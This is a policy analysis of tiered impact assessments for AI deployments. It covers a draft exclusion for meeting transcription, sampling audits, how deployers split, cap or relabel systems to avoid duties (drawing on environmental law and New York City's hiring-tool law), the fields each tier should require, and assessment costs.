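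### Drafting an exclusion for meeting transcription

AI transcription is a good candidate for an exclusion. Many organisations use it, most of their meetings are harmless, and nobody would learn much from thousands of assessments of transcribing staff meetings. The draft exclusion below uses invented figures and follows the American steps, but adds an expiry date.

1. An organisation may use AI to transcribe its meetings and interviews, and to summarise the transcripts for the people who took part, without an individual assessment.
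2. This exclusion applies only if participants know about the tool and can have it switched off. Someone who was present must correct the text before anyone relies on it, and the organisation must keep the recording for 30 days so that people can check disputed passages. The tool must not score speakers, infer their emotions or recommend decisions about them.
3. The regulator relies on 300 short assessments from 120 organisations, none of which found a significant effect. It also relies on tests of the six most widely used tools with speakers of different ages and accents, including people with speech conditions. It has published both.
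4. The exclusion does not apply if someone may use the transcript as evidence in a decision about a person's liberty, immigration status, benefits, job, medical treatment or custody of a child. Examples are asylum interviews, disciplinary hearings and medical consultations. It also does not apply to a language or speech condition for which nobody has tested the tool. In these circumstances the organisation must first write a short assessment.
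5. The organisation must publish one entry for each tool and each kind of meeting. The entry gives the version of the tool, the teams that use it, the approximate number of meetings a year and the job title of the person who checked for the circumstances in clause 4.
6. This exclusion expires on 31 December 2028. The regulator may renew it only after publishing the results of a random sample of excluded uses.

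Clause 3 needs a large number of assessments because a small sample can easily miss a rare harm. Even with 300 assessments, if one use in 100 were harmful, the regulator would find no harm about 5% of the time. The evidence in the draft therefore supports the claim that harm is rare but can't show that it never happens.

The tests in clause 3 also matter, since an organisation that wrote an assessment may not have noticed its tool's errors. Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, inserted entire invented phrases in about 1% of the recordings they tested, and somewhat more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder. Newer tools may do this less, so the regulator should test the ones people are using now.

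The asylum example in clause 4 departs from the EU's approach. The European Commission lists transcribing and neutrally summarising asylum interviews among the preparatory tasks that can be exempt. The Commission has a reasonable argument, because transcribing an interview does not involve evaluating the applicant, and tired officials also make mistakes when taking notes.

But an asylum decision can depend on whether the applicant's story is consistent. Suppose an applicant says "my brother's wife" and the tool writes "my wife". A second tool highlights every difference in wording between this interview and an earlier one, another task the European Commission lists as one that can be exempt. An official sees a contradiction that the applicant never made. The draft guidelines would treat the two tools as one system if their combined output materially influenced the case, but an office that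 bought them two years apart might not think of them as one system.

The EU had little room for compromise because a listed system is either high-risk or exempt. Under a law with a middle tier, the asylum office could write a short assessment, test the tool in the applicants' languages, and let applicants correct the transcript before anyone used it. This would take much less work than the full high-risk duties.

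Clause 4 could also do harm if the regulator applied it rigidly. A deaf employee who depends on live captions should not lose them while the employer writes a document about an untested accent or language. The regulator could let captions continue in the meantime, as long as nobody saved the caption text.

The limits in clause 2 guard against changes in the product. A supplier might add a feature that rates how engaged each speaker sounds and switch it on for every customer. The organisation would then be outside the exclusion without having done anything. Because the entry names the version, someone at least has a reason to check after an update. Expiry gives a similar reason to review the exclusion as a whole. The draft's period of about two years may be too short for a product that hardly changes, but renewing a good exclusion takes little work if the regulator has been sampling throughout.

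### Using samples to find a bad exclusion

Suppose 10,000 uses of transcription tools rely on this exclusion. Each year the regulator picks 300 at random to be checked by someone from outside the organisation. The checker compares a few transcripts with the recordings, asks who used the text and finds out whether it affected a decision about anyone. At $2,000 per check, the sample costs $600,000 a year, whereas checking all 10,000 uses would cost $20 million.

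If one use in 200 is harmful, the sample will contain one or two harmful cases on average. If one in 20 is harmful, it will contain about 15. A regulator that suspends the exclusion whenever it finds six or more would make the wrong choice less than 1% of the time in either situation. The regulator should set this threshold before it sees the results, because afterwards there will be pressure to explain the harmful cases away.

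A simple random sample works less well when the harm is concentrated in one kind of meeting. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 uses are in disciplinary hearings, where staff have overlooked clause 4, and 100 of those uses cause harm. The table compares a simple random sample with one that takes half its cases from the hearings.

| Kind of meeting | Uses | Harmful | Simple sample of 300: checked | Simple sample: harmful cases expected | Divided sample of 300: checked | Divided sample: harmful cases expected |
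|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meetings | 9,600 | 10 | 288 | 0.3 | 150 | 0.2 |
| Disciplinary hearings | 400 | 100 | 12 | 3 | 150 | 37.5 |

With the simple sample, the regulator would find about three harmful cases and would usually leave the exclusion unchanged. With the divided sample, it would find about 38, almost all in disciplinary hearings. It could then warn employers about hearings and keep the exclusion for everyone else. The regulator can divide the sample this way only if it knows which uses involve hearings, so clause 5 requires a separate entry for each kind of meeting.

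Collective reporting makes this kind of check much harder. If an agency reports only that it uses AI to transcribe meetings, a regulator has no list of separate uses to sample. Environmental researchers have a similar difficulty, and Zapatka and Landau recommend that every federal agency publish its exclusion decisions. For AI, a one-line entry per use would be enough. Sampling will still miss organisations that never make an entry, so the regulator also needs to take complaints and occasionally visit organisations that report nothing.

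The checker has to work quickly because recordings can be kept for only 30 days. Keeping them longer would make checking easier but would leave more private conversations for someone to steal or misuse. The regulator could instead tell the selected organisations to keep their next few recordings until the checker has finished, but the organisations might then correct those transcripts more carefully than usual.

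Other regulators may have copied an exclusion by the time a sample reveals a problem with it. The regulator that wrote the exclusion should send them the results, and each should have to stop using the old text within a few months unless it publishes evidence that its own deployments are different.

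## Preventing avoidance: splitting, staying just below the line and relabelling

Any rule that sorts deployments into tiers gives deployers a reason to seek a lower tier. Some will make their systems less harmful, which the law should welcome. Others will present one large project as several small ones, keep it just under a threshold, or describe it so that the duty seems not to apply. A regulator may be unable to tell these cases apart, because it receives no assessment in any of them.

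### Splitting one project into several

In the 2000s Madrid rebuilt almost all of its urban ring road, the M-30. The city divided the work into 15 sub-projects, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. The group Ecologistas en Acción objected that the northern section had never had an environmental impact assessment, and a Spanish court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

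The Court ruled in July 2008 (*Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid*, C-142/07) that splitting a project does not remove the duty to assess it if the parts, taken together, are likely to have significant effects. The city had also approved the work as "refurbishment and improvement", while the Directive referred to constructing roads. The Court held that refurbishment counts as construction if its size and the way it is carried out make it equivalent.

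Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* noted that the ruling came too late for the M-30, which was almost complete by then. To prevent splitting, a regulator has to notice it before the first part goes ahead.

American lawyers call the practice segmentation. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had assessed a logging road in Idaho separately from the timber sales it was meant to serve. A federal appeals court required a single assessment because neither would have gone ahead without the other. In 2014 another appeals court reached a similar result for four upgrades to one gas pipeline, which the regulator had reviewed separately. For highways, the federal test has traditionally been whether a section has sensible end points, would be useful if nobody built the rest, and leaves other options open for later sections.

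Cumulative effects can arise without anyone trying to avoid a duty. Ten companies may each drain a corner of a marsh that could have survived the loss of any one corner. The Council on Environmental Quality's regulations used to require agencies to consider such projects together, whoever carried them out. Since the Council removed its regulations in 2025, no central rule requires this. The Supreme Court also ruled that year, in a case about a railway for Utah oil, that an agency may usually leave out the effects of separate projects, such as the extra drilling the railway would encourage. Agencies still can't treat closely linked parts of a project as unrelated, but they have more freedom to decide where a project ends.

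A software deployment is easier to split than a highway project. Suppose a city scores 12,500 families for welfare fraud, and the law requires an assessment for any tool that scores more than 3,000 families. The city could avoid the assessment by registering five district tools that cover 2,500 families each, even though all five run the same model. The highway test works fairly well here, because an official can ask whether the city would have bought the tool for one district alone.

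The test works less well for a chain of tools. A company might register one tool that extracts facts from CVs, another that ranks the candidates and a third that books interviews, and each would be useful by itself. A better test for a chain is whether one tool's output feeds into a decision that another tool makes or influences.

A split deployment appears in a register as several entries with the same owner, supplier and start date, whose sizes add up to more than the threshold. A bank that buys unrelated tools from one supplier in the same month would produce a similar pattern, so the pattern is reason to question the owner but not, on its own, to impose a penalty.

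### Staying just below a threshold

In England, solar farms above 50 megawatts used to need consent from a national minister, while smaller ones needed only the local council's permission. PV Tech's *UK large-scale post-subsidy pipeline soars 67% in just six months, topping 4.2GW* suggested that six 50-megawatt sites were probably far less risky for a developer than one 300-megawatt site. It counted 220 sites outside the national process and three inside it. Those figures don't show how many sites were just below 50 megawatts, and many would have been small anyway. But the government accepted that the limit was distorting developers' choices and raised it to 100 megawatts at the end of 2025. A smaller farm could still need an environmental assessment, so developers were mainly avoiding the national process.

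British gas power stations of 300 megawatts or more had to keep space for equipment to capture carbon dioxide, and the energy company Drax planned four of 299 megawatts each. England has since replaced the rule with one that has no minimum size. In the United States, the economists Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key reported in 2011 that some pig farms had stayed below 2,500 pigs of 55 pounds or more, the size at which federal pollution rules treat a farm as large.

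Some of the best measurements of avoidance come from France, where employment law adds many duties when a firm reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in 2016 that more than twice as many manufacturing firms reported 49 workers as reported 50. Later researchers found a much smaller gap in payroll records, which suggests that many firms had under-reported their staff rather than limited their hiring. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if it relied on deployers to count the people affected.

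A regulator can estimate the size of a cluster by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers well away from the threshold and extending the curve through the range around it. The table shows this calculation for an invented register of AI deployments with an assessment threshold of 3,000 people.

| People affected | Deployments expected | Deployments registered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600–2,799 | 26 | 26 |
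| 2,800–2,999 | 25 | 58 |
| 3,000–3,199 | 24 | 6 |
| 3,200–3,399 | 23 | 12 |
| 3,400–3,599 | 22 | 18 |
| 3,600–3,799 | 21 | 21 |

The band just below the threshold has 33 more deployments than expected, and the three bands above it have 33 fewer. About 33 deployers therefore seem to have moved below the threshold, but the plot doesn't show which of the 58 they are, or whether they affected fewer people or only reported fewer. The cluster might also have a cause other than avoidance, such as a supplier that sells licences for up to 2,999 people. The regulator can check by drawing the same plot for the years before the law, or for a country with a different threshold. If the cluster appears there too, the threshold probably didn't cause it.

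### Relabelling: hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a deployer can avoid duties just by changing how it describes its system. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city has had to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. But a ratio below 0.8 can draw scrutiny under federal discrimination law, so an employer that posts a poor result may give potential plaintiffs evidence.

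The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, interprets this phrase to cover an employer that does one of three things:

- relies solely on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment

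While the department was writing its rule, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* called for a revision that would protect more job seekers.

The second condition is especially easy to escape. Suppose an employer gives an AI score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a recruiter's reading of the CV 30%. The AI score has the largest weight, so the law applies. The employer then merges the interview and the CV reading into a single "recruiter assessment" worth 60%. The AI score no longer has the largest weight, so the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply, even though every candidate's total is unchanged.

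*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted audits.

The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding a bad result. It might also have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or sent its notices by email. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. The researchers call this situation *null compliance*.

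The 5% figure is almost impossible to interpret without knowing how many of the 267 employers used tools that the law covered. If 30% did, about 80 should have posted audits, and the 14 that posted them would be a compliance rate of 17%. If only 6% did, 16 should have posted audits and the rate would be 88%.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, but their replies did not settle the matter. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool.

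There is some evidence that employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market had ratios below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began searching, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, possibly because it had stopped using the tool. Publication was still uncommon a year later. Gerchick (2025) gathered every public audit known by early November 2024 and found 44 reports.

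### The audit of the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had received only two complaints about these tools, according to Hoodline (2026). One reason may be that complaints got lost. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Another reason is that rejected applicants can't easily tell whether a tool played a part.

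The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The comparison is useful for judging the quality of the department's reviews, but it is little help in measuring relabelling, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. Neither review examined an employer that had decided the law didn't apply to it.

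In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. It saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a system that relies on complaints would produce little evidence either way.

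Local Law 144 remains in force in December 2026, and enforcement may become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more staff and money, and a new data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their hiring tools now. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. More investigators would help, but they would still have to apply a test that depends on how each employer weighs its criteria.

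### Telling avoidance from improvement

One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. This was a real change, because the tools could no longer harm applicants for the New York jobs. Whether hiring became fairer depends on the people who replaced the tools, and the law doesn't require audits of their decisions.

Dropping a tool can also cause an employer problems. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, said in a comment posted on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, about 29 per post. It said that it needed data analytics to process them, and that giving candidates ten business days' notice would prolong staff shortages. An employer in that position may have good reasons for not wanting the law to apply to it.

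The best way to tell whether a change reduces harm or only avoids the duty is to compare the likely harm before and after it. If a solar developer cuts a farm from 60 megawatts to 49.9 by leaving a wet meadow alone, the threshold has protected the meadow without an assessment. Some Danish developers have redesigned projects similarly during screening. If the developer still covers the meadow with panels but installs smaller inverters, which limit the power the farm can deliver, the change does nothing to protect the meadow.

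An employer reduces the influence of its AI hiring tool if it removes a video-analysis feature and has recruiters read every application, but not if it only merges two rows of its scoring sheet. A change of label deserves an explanation when the system, its task and the number of people affected all stay the same. Outsiders could reasonably ask the US agencies that removed high-impact labels in April 2026 to explain why they did so.

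A redesign that actually reduces harm should be able to lower a deployer's tier, just as confirmed safeguards should under a scored questionnaire. The deployer could file a short note explaining what it changed, how the change reduces the harm, and what would return the system to the higher tier.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Counting related deployments together is the main defence against splitting. American energy law is a useful model because it gives advantages to renewable plants of up to 80 megawatts, which encourages developers to split larger ones. Since 2020, the federal regulator has treated plants with the same owner and energy source as one if they are within a mile of each other, and as separate if they are at least ten miles apart. Between those distances, it presumes they are separate unless someone shows otherwise.

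An AI law could treat deployments as one if the same organisation uses the same model for the same purpose, and as separate if they have different purposes and share no data. A presumption could settle the cases in between. The five fraud tools would then need one assessment, at perhaps $20,000 plus a short annex for each district. But the rule could combine too many deployments. A university shouldn't have to assess its library chatbot just because another department uses the same model to screen applicants.

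A yearly total catches a tool that handles few people at a time. One that scores 250 people a week may never have more than a few hundred cases open, but it affects up to 13,000 people a year. The total should cover any twelve consecutive months. With calendar years, a deployer could score 2,900 people from July to December and another 2,900 from January to June without exceeding 3,000 in either year. The drawback is the record-keeping, especially if the deployer must recognise the same person in several batches, which may mean storing personal data for longer.

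To prevent relabelling, the law should require deployers to file their reasons whenever they conclude that a tool is "not covered". This works only if the law identifies who has to file. *Null Compliance* recommends defining the tools by their purpose, so that the law covers any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The paper recommends applying the full duty to all of these systems. A lighter version would require every employer with such a system to file either an audit or a reason for not needing one.

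If 5,000 employers each spent two hours writing a reason, at $75 an hour, the filings would cost $750,000. An employer that used such a system and filed nothing would then be in breach, and one that filed a false reason would have made a statement that an investigator could disprove. The filings would also help supply the denominator the Cornell researchers lacked.

Someone then has to check the filings. Auditing a random 200 of the 5,000 at $2,000 each would cost $400,000. If 15% of the reasons in the sample were wrong, the regulator could be fairly confident that the true share was between 10% and 20%. But a 4% chance of an audit is a weak deterrent. If avoiding an assessment saves $20,000, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000 to make avoidance unprofitable on average. Penalties under Local Law 144 start at $500 and could theoretically reach $547,500, at $1,500 a day for a whole year.

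Regulators can deter more avoidance on the same budget by aiming most audits at suspicious filings. Suppose 500 of 5,000 filings look suspicious because the tool ranks people, its label changed recently, or its numbers are just below the threshold. If the regulator audits 150 of those, each has a 30% chance of selection, and a penalty of about $67,000 is enough to deter avoidance. The other 50 audits should be chosen at random from the remaining 4,500 filings, because the regulator may be wrong about which filings are suspicious.

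Once a register exists, plotting how many deployers fall near each threshold takes little work, but deployers below the threshold must also report their size, or the plot will show only those above it. The plot also misses organisations that never register. To detect them, the regulator could ask suppliers how many customers in its territory use each tool and compare the answer with the register. Suppliers will object that their customer lists are confidential, so the law could require only a total at first, and names when the gap is large. Even this would be difficult in New York City, because Local Law 144 places its duties on employers and many of the companies that build the tools are outside the city.

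## Setting what each tier must contain and what it costs

Regulators can detect split systems and suspicious clusters only if deployers report comparable facts, so a law has to specify which fields deployers must complete in each tier. Those fields also determine most of the cost. Three existing sets of rules are useful models.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses a system on the Annex III list. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. The current text, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts critical infrastructure. A private employer with a recruitment tool has no duty under Article 27, although the tool is high-risk. The duty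 starts on 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a draft questionnaire is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to their national authority.

California's rules on privacy risk assessments took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) lists six activities that trigger an assessment, including selling personal information and using automated technology to make important decisions, such as whom to hire, without meaningful human involvement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a business must finish the assessment before it starts the activity, regularly send the agency information about its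 assessments, and hand over the full report on demand.

OMB's form for US federal agencies' yearly AI inventories has 23 general fields, though not all apply to every use, and nine more for fully deployed high-impact uses.

### The fields in each tier

The table combines these rules with the environmental model. Each tier also includes everything in the tier to its left.

| Field | Listing | Short assessment | Full assessment |
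|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The task, and the decision it feeds into | How staff use the output, and how often | The settings, such as the cut-off score, and the reasons for them |
| People affected | Approximate number a year, and who they are | Groups that may fare worse than others | What people from those groups told the deployer |
| Alternatives | None | Doing the job without AI | Several options, including no AI and a simpler tool, compared on the same measures |
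| Test results | Whether anyone has tested the system, with a link | Error rates and the number of test cases | Error rates by group on the deployer's own cases, with an outside check |
| Mitigation | None | Each measure, and the harm it should reduce | Who carries it out, by when, and evidence that it works |
| Monitoring | Date of the next review | What the deployer will measure, and how often | The results that would make the deployer suspend the system |
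| Person who decides | Job title and contact details | Name of the official who approves the use | Name of a senior official, with written reasons for going ahead |

A listing should take an hour or two to complete, and the regulator should publish it. A short assessment might run to ten pages. As in environmental law, it would end with either a signed finding that the remaining risks are minor or a decision to write a full assessment.

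Several of these fields are missing from the existing rules. Article 27 requires deployers to describe the categories of people affected but not to count them, and the US form requires neither. The form includes the demographic variables that a model uses as inputs, but a model can treat older claimants worse without having their ages. California's final rules come closer. They kept five requirements from an earlier draft, which the National Law Review's *California’s Privacy Regulator Had a Busy November, Risk Assessment Edition* lists as the approximate number of people, how long the business would keep their data, the benefits, the negative impacts and the safeguards.

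Article 27 and the US form also leave out alternatives. In environmental law, comparing alternatives is the core of a full statement, and since 2023 NEPA has also required agencies to consider the harm of not going ahead. Both comparisons would matter to an office that handles 200,000 disability claims a year. Suppose claimants now wait 30 weeks and officers wrongly refuse 4% of claims. An AI tool would cut the wait to 12 weeks but raise wrong refusals to 5%, which is 2,000 more a year. An assessment of the tool alone would include the 5% but leave out the 30-week wait without it. A simple rule that sends complete files to officers first might cut the wait to 16 weeks with no extra refusals, but the office may never think of it unless it has to write down alternatives.

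The US form covers test results only with a multiple-choice question about whether the agency tested the system. Of the nine fields for high-impact uses, only the one on potential impacts has space for free text. An agency could therefore report that it had tested a tool without revealing that the tool performed badly. The number of test cases matters too, because a tool that makes no errors in 40 cases could still have a true error rate of 7%.

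Article 26 of the AI Act already requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, keep the logs for at least six months, and stop using a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. A full assessment should set a numerical threshold for stopping. For example, the benefits office might promise to suspend its tool if appeals overturn more than 10% of refusals in a month. It should choose the threshold before launch, because staff will come to depend on the tool once it is in use.

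California requires the report to name the people who reviewed and approved it, including someone with a say in whether the activity goes ahead. Article 27 doesn't require deployers to name reviewers or to consult the people affected. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an ethics advice note for EU-funded researchers, includes participation in the method. Consultation takes weeks to organise, so the table includes it only in full assessments.

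Some deployments can't wait for an assessment. OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard after determining in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. A similar exception could let a hospital use a triage tool during an epidemic and complete the assessment a few months later.

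### How long environmental reviews take

The median final EIS issued in 2024 took 2.2 years from the public notice that starts the process, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). In 2019 the median was 3.6 years. Environmental assessments, the middle tier, are much quicker. Those that the Department of Transportation both started and finished between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average, although this figure excludes any still unfinished at the end of 2023.

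In *2024 Annual NEPA Report*, Nicholson, Danko and colleagues (2025) report a median of 2.8 years and a mean of 4.4 for the same year. Unlike the Council, they included supplements to earlier statements. The Forest Service wrote both the quickest statement in their data, which took 203 days, and the slowest, which took 17 years. They write that agencies finished 52.5% of statements within two years, but the percentages in their table add up to 33%. The Council's figure is 41%.

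Few projects face such a wait, because full statements make up only about 1% of reviews. But the statements are long. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2017)* (2019) covers 568 final statements. The main text had a median of 445 pages and a mean of 669, and the appendices had a median of 432 and a mean of 1,037. A few very long statements raise the means. Five statements for a national emergency communications network averaged 6,108 pages, and without them the main text's mean would be about 621.

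The GAO reported in 2014 that the Department of Energy's median payment to contractors was $1.4 million for an EIS and $65,000 for an EA, not counting the time of the department's own staff. Moving a project from the middle tier to the top one therefore multiplied the contractor's bill by more than twenty, and many sponsors will redesign a project to avoid that.

### What page and time limits changed

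Under regulations in force since 1978, agencies were supposed to keep the main text of a statement under 150 pages normally, or 300 for unusually complex projects. Only about 7% of the statements from 2013 to 2017 had 150 pages or fewer, and 25% had 300 or fewer. The Council on Environmental Quality counted some pages that the limit did not cover, such as tables of contents and some replies to public comments. Compliance was therefore somewhat better than these figures suggest, but most agencies evidently treated the limit as advice.

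Congress put the limits into the statute in 2023, including a 75-page limit for an EA. Citations and appendices do not count toward the page limit, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison* (2025) shows. NASA's *Page limits* also excludes maps, graphs and tables. Agencies now have two years to complete an EIS and one year to complete an EA, but they can extend both deadlines. Legal Planet's *The New NEPA* (2023) links some of these changes to a desire to speed up permits for new projects.

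It is still unclear whether the page limits reduced the work. The consultancy ICF predicted in *New amendments to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023* that technical analysis would move into appendices and that the main document would become an extended executive summary. Testing this prediction would require total page counts, including appendices, from before and after 2023. A statement with 445 pages of text and 432 of appendices could meet the 150-page limit by moving 295 pages into the appendices, and the total would still be 877. A shorter main document might be useful anyway, since a resident or a busy official is more likely to read 150 pages than 445.

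The evidence on deadlines is no stronger. Reviews were getting faster well before Congress set the deadline in June 2023, and agencies had already begun many of the statements issued in 2024 by then. The Council on Environmental Quality said in January 2025 that no data could yet show the deadline's effect. Agencies can also study a project before publishing the formal notice, which shortens the recorded time without reducing the work.

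Since July 2025, a project's sponsor has also been able to pay a fee of 125% of the review's cost to get a deadline of one year for an EIS or 180 days for an EA, according to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026). For a $1.4 million statement, the fee would be $1.75 million. An AI regulator could copy this if the fees paid for additional assessors. If the same staff handled every case, deployers who couldn't afford the fee would wait longer.

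A drafter could limit the main text of AI assessments to ten pages and let deployers attach test results as a data file in a standard format. Officials would then have a short document to read, and researchers could compare hundreds of systems without copying figures out of appendices.

### Counting the hours

US agencies reported 3,611 AI uses in 2025, including the 445 high-impact ones. If every use needed a 200-hour assessment, agencies would spend 722,200 hours, or about 401 working years of 1,800 hours each. If only the 445 high-impact uses needed one and the other 3,166 took ten hours each, the total would be 120,660 hours, or about 67 working years. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

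| Assumption | Hours if every use gets an assessment | Hours with two tiers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours for an assessment, 10 for other uses | 722,200 | 120,660 | 83% |
| An assessment takes 80 hours | 288,880 | 67,260 | 77% |
| An assessment takes 500 hours | 1,805,500 | 254,160 | 86% |
| Other uses take 2 hours | 722,200 | 95,332 | 87% |
| Other uses take 40 hours | 722,200 | 215,640 | 70% |
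| 890 uses need an assessment | 722,200 | 205,210 | 72% |

Let *s* be the share of uses that need an assessment, and *r* the time for a lighter entry divided by the time for an assessment. The two-tier system then takes

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

of the hours that the uniform system would take. In the first row this is 0.123 + 0.877 × 0.05, or about 0.167. With *s* at 12.3%, the saving can't exceed 88% even if the lighter entries take no time at all.

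A drafter who wants to reduce the hours further could copy the structure of environmental law, where only about 1% of reviews are in the top tier. For example, the 36 riskiest AI uses could receive a full assessment of 1,000 hours, the other 409 high-impact uses a short one of 100 hours, and the remaining 3,166 a two-hour listing. The total would be 83,232 hours, almost a third less than in the two-tier system, even though each of the 36 would receive five times as many hours. The drawback is that each of the 409 would receive half as many, so a harmful system that the regulator wrongly left out of the top 36 would be harder to detect.

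Light treatment also allows preventable harm if many of the 3,166 lower-tier uses are harmful. At $100 an hour, giving them all a 200-hour assessment instead of a ten-hour entry would cost about $60 million more. If 1% of the uses were harmful and an assessment prevented the harm one time in four, the assessments would prevent about eight harms at $7.6 million each. If 5% were harmful, the cost per harm prevented would fall to $1.5 million, which might be reasonable for stopping a system that wrongly separates children from their families.

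In 2012 the European Commission estimated that a data protection impact assessment would cost €14,000 for a small project, €34,500 for a medium one and €149,000 for a large one. At €70 an hour, these figures correspond to about 200, 490 and 2,130 hours, so the example above, which uses 200 hours, assumes that every assessment is for a small project.

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system would cost the developer €6,000 to €7,000, and that human oversight would cost the user €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The European Parliament added the fundamental rights assessment later, so neither figure includes it. California's privacy agency first estimated that its new rules would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year, then lowered the estimate to about $1.2 billion after narrowing the rules. Both totals include cybersecurity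 audits and other duties, so they overstate the cost of risk assessments alone.

A better estimate for Article 27 may soon be possible. The European Commission has invited deployers to try the draft questionnaire on one of their own systems. If the Commission asks them to record the hours they spend, it could publish the median and the range before the duty starts.

### One assessment for many deployers

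In 2012 the US Department of the Interior completed a single study of solar power on federal land in six south-western states and marked out 17 zones where it expected fewer conflicts. When companies proposed three solar plants in one of these zones, at Dry Lake in Nevada, officials reviewed them in under ten months, which the department said was less than half the time earlier reviews had taken. The 2012 study had already covered the common questions, so officials could concentrate on each site.

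Agencies also adopted each other's statements 74 times from 2019 to 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. Nicholson and colleagues report that seven of the 16 adoptions in 2024 involved offshore wind statements by the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management. The adopting agencies had to make their own decisions about the same projects but did not need to study the same area again.

Article 27 contains a similar rule for AI. In "similar cases", a deployer may rely on an earlier fundamental rights assessment or on one by the developer. Suppose 1,000 employers buy the same hiring tool. If each does its own assessment and each assessment takes 200 hours, the total is 200,000 hours. If the developer works 2,000 hours on a shared assessment and each employer adds 30, the total is 32,000. The shared assessment would also receive ten times as many hours as any of the separate ones. But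 a mistake in it would affect all 1,000 employers, so an outside expert should review it.

The deployer still has to check that the developer's results apply to its own population. Suppose a developer tests a claims tool on 10,000 claims, 300 of them in Spanish, and the tool makes errors on 2% of the English claims and 12% of the Spanish ones. The overall error rate is 2.3%. In a city where 40% of claims are in Spanish, the overall rate would be 6%. The city can work this out in minutes if the developer publishes the rate for each language, but with only the 2.3% figure, it won't know it has a problem until it runs its own test.

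A developer also can't know how many claims each officer reads in a day, whether officers have authority to overrule the tool, where the office has set the cut-off score, or how claimants can complain. The deployer must add these facts, its comparison of alternatives, and the name of the person who approved the use. It should also identify the version of the tool it uses, because the shared assessment may describe an older one. Deployers who find errors should report them to the developer, who should then warn other deployers.

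An organisation may also have to write a data protection assessment of the same system. In July 2026 the European Union changed Article 27 so that a deployer can refer to the relevant parts of that assessment or copy them, which should reduce duplication. The combined form may still be long. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa in Catalonia is 64 pages when blank, close to the limit for a finished EA.

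### When a change calls for a new assessment

US agencies write a supplemental statement when a project changes substantially or when significant new information emerges about its effects. They issued final supplements for 106 actions from 2019 to 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. The Supreme Court held in 1989 (*Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*) that an agency need not write a supplement every time new information appears. The duty also lasts only while the agency still has a decision to make, so it normally ends once a project is complete. An organisation running an AI system can switch it off at any time, so its duty to reassess should last as long as it uses the system.

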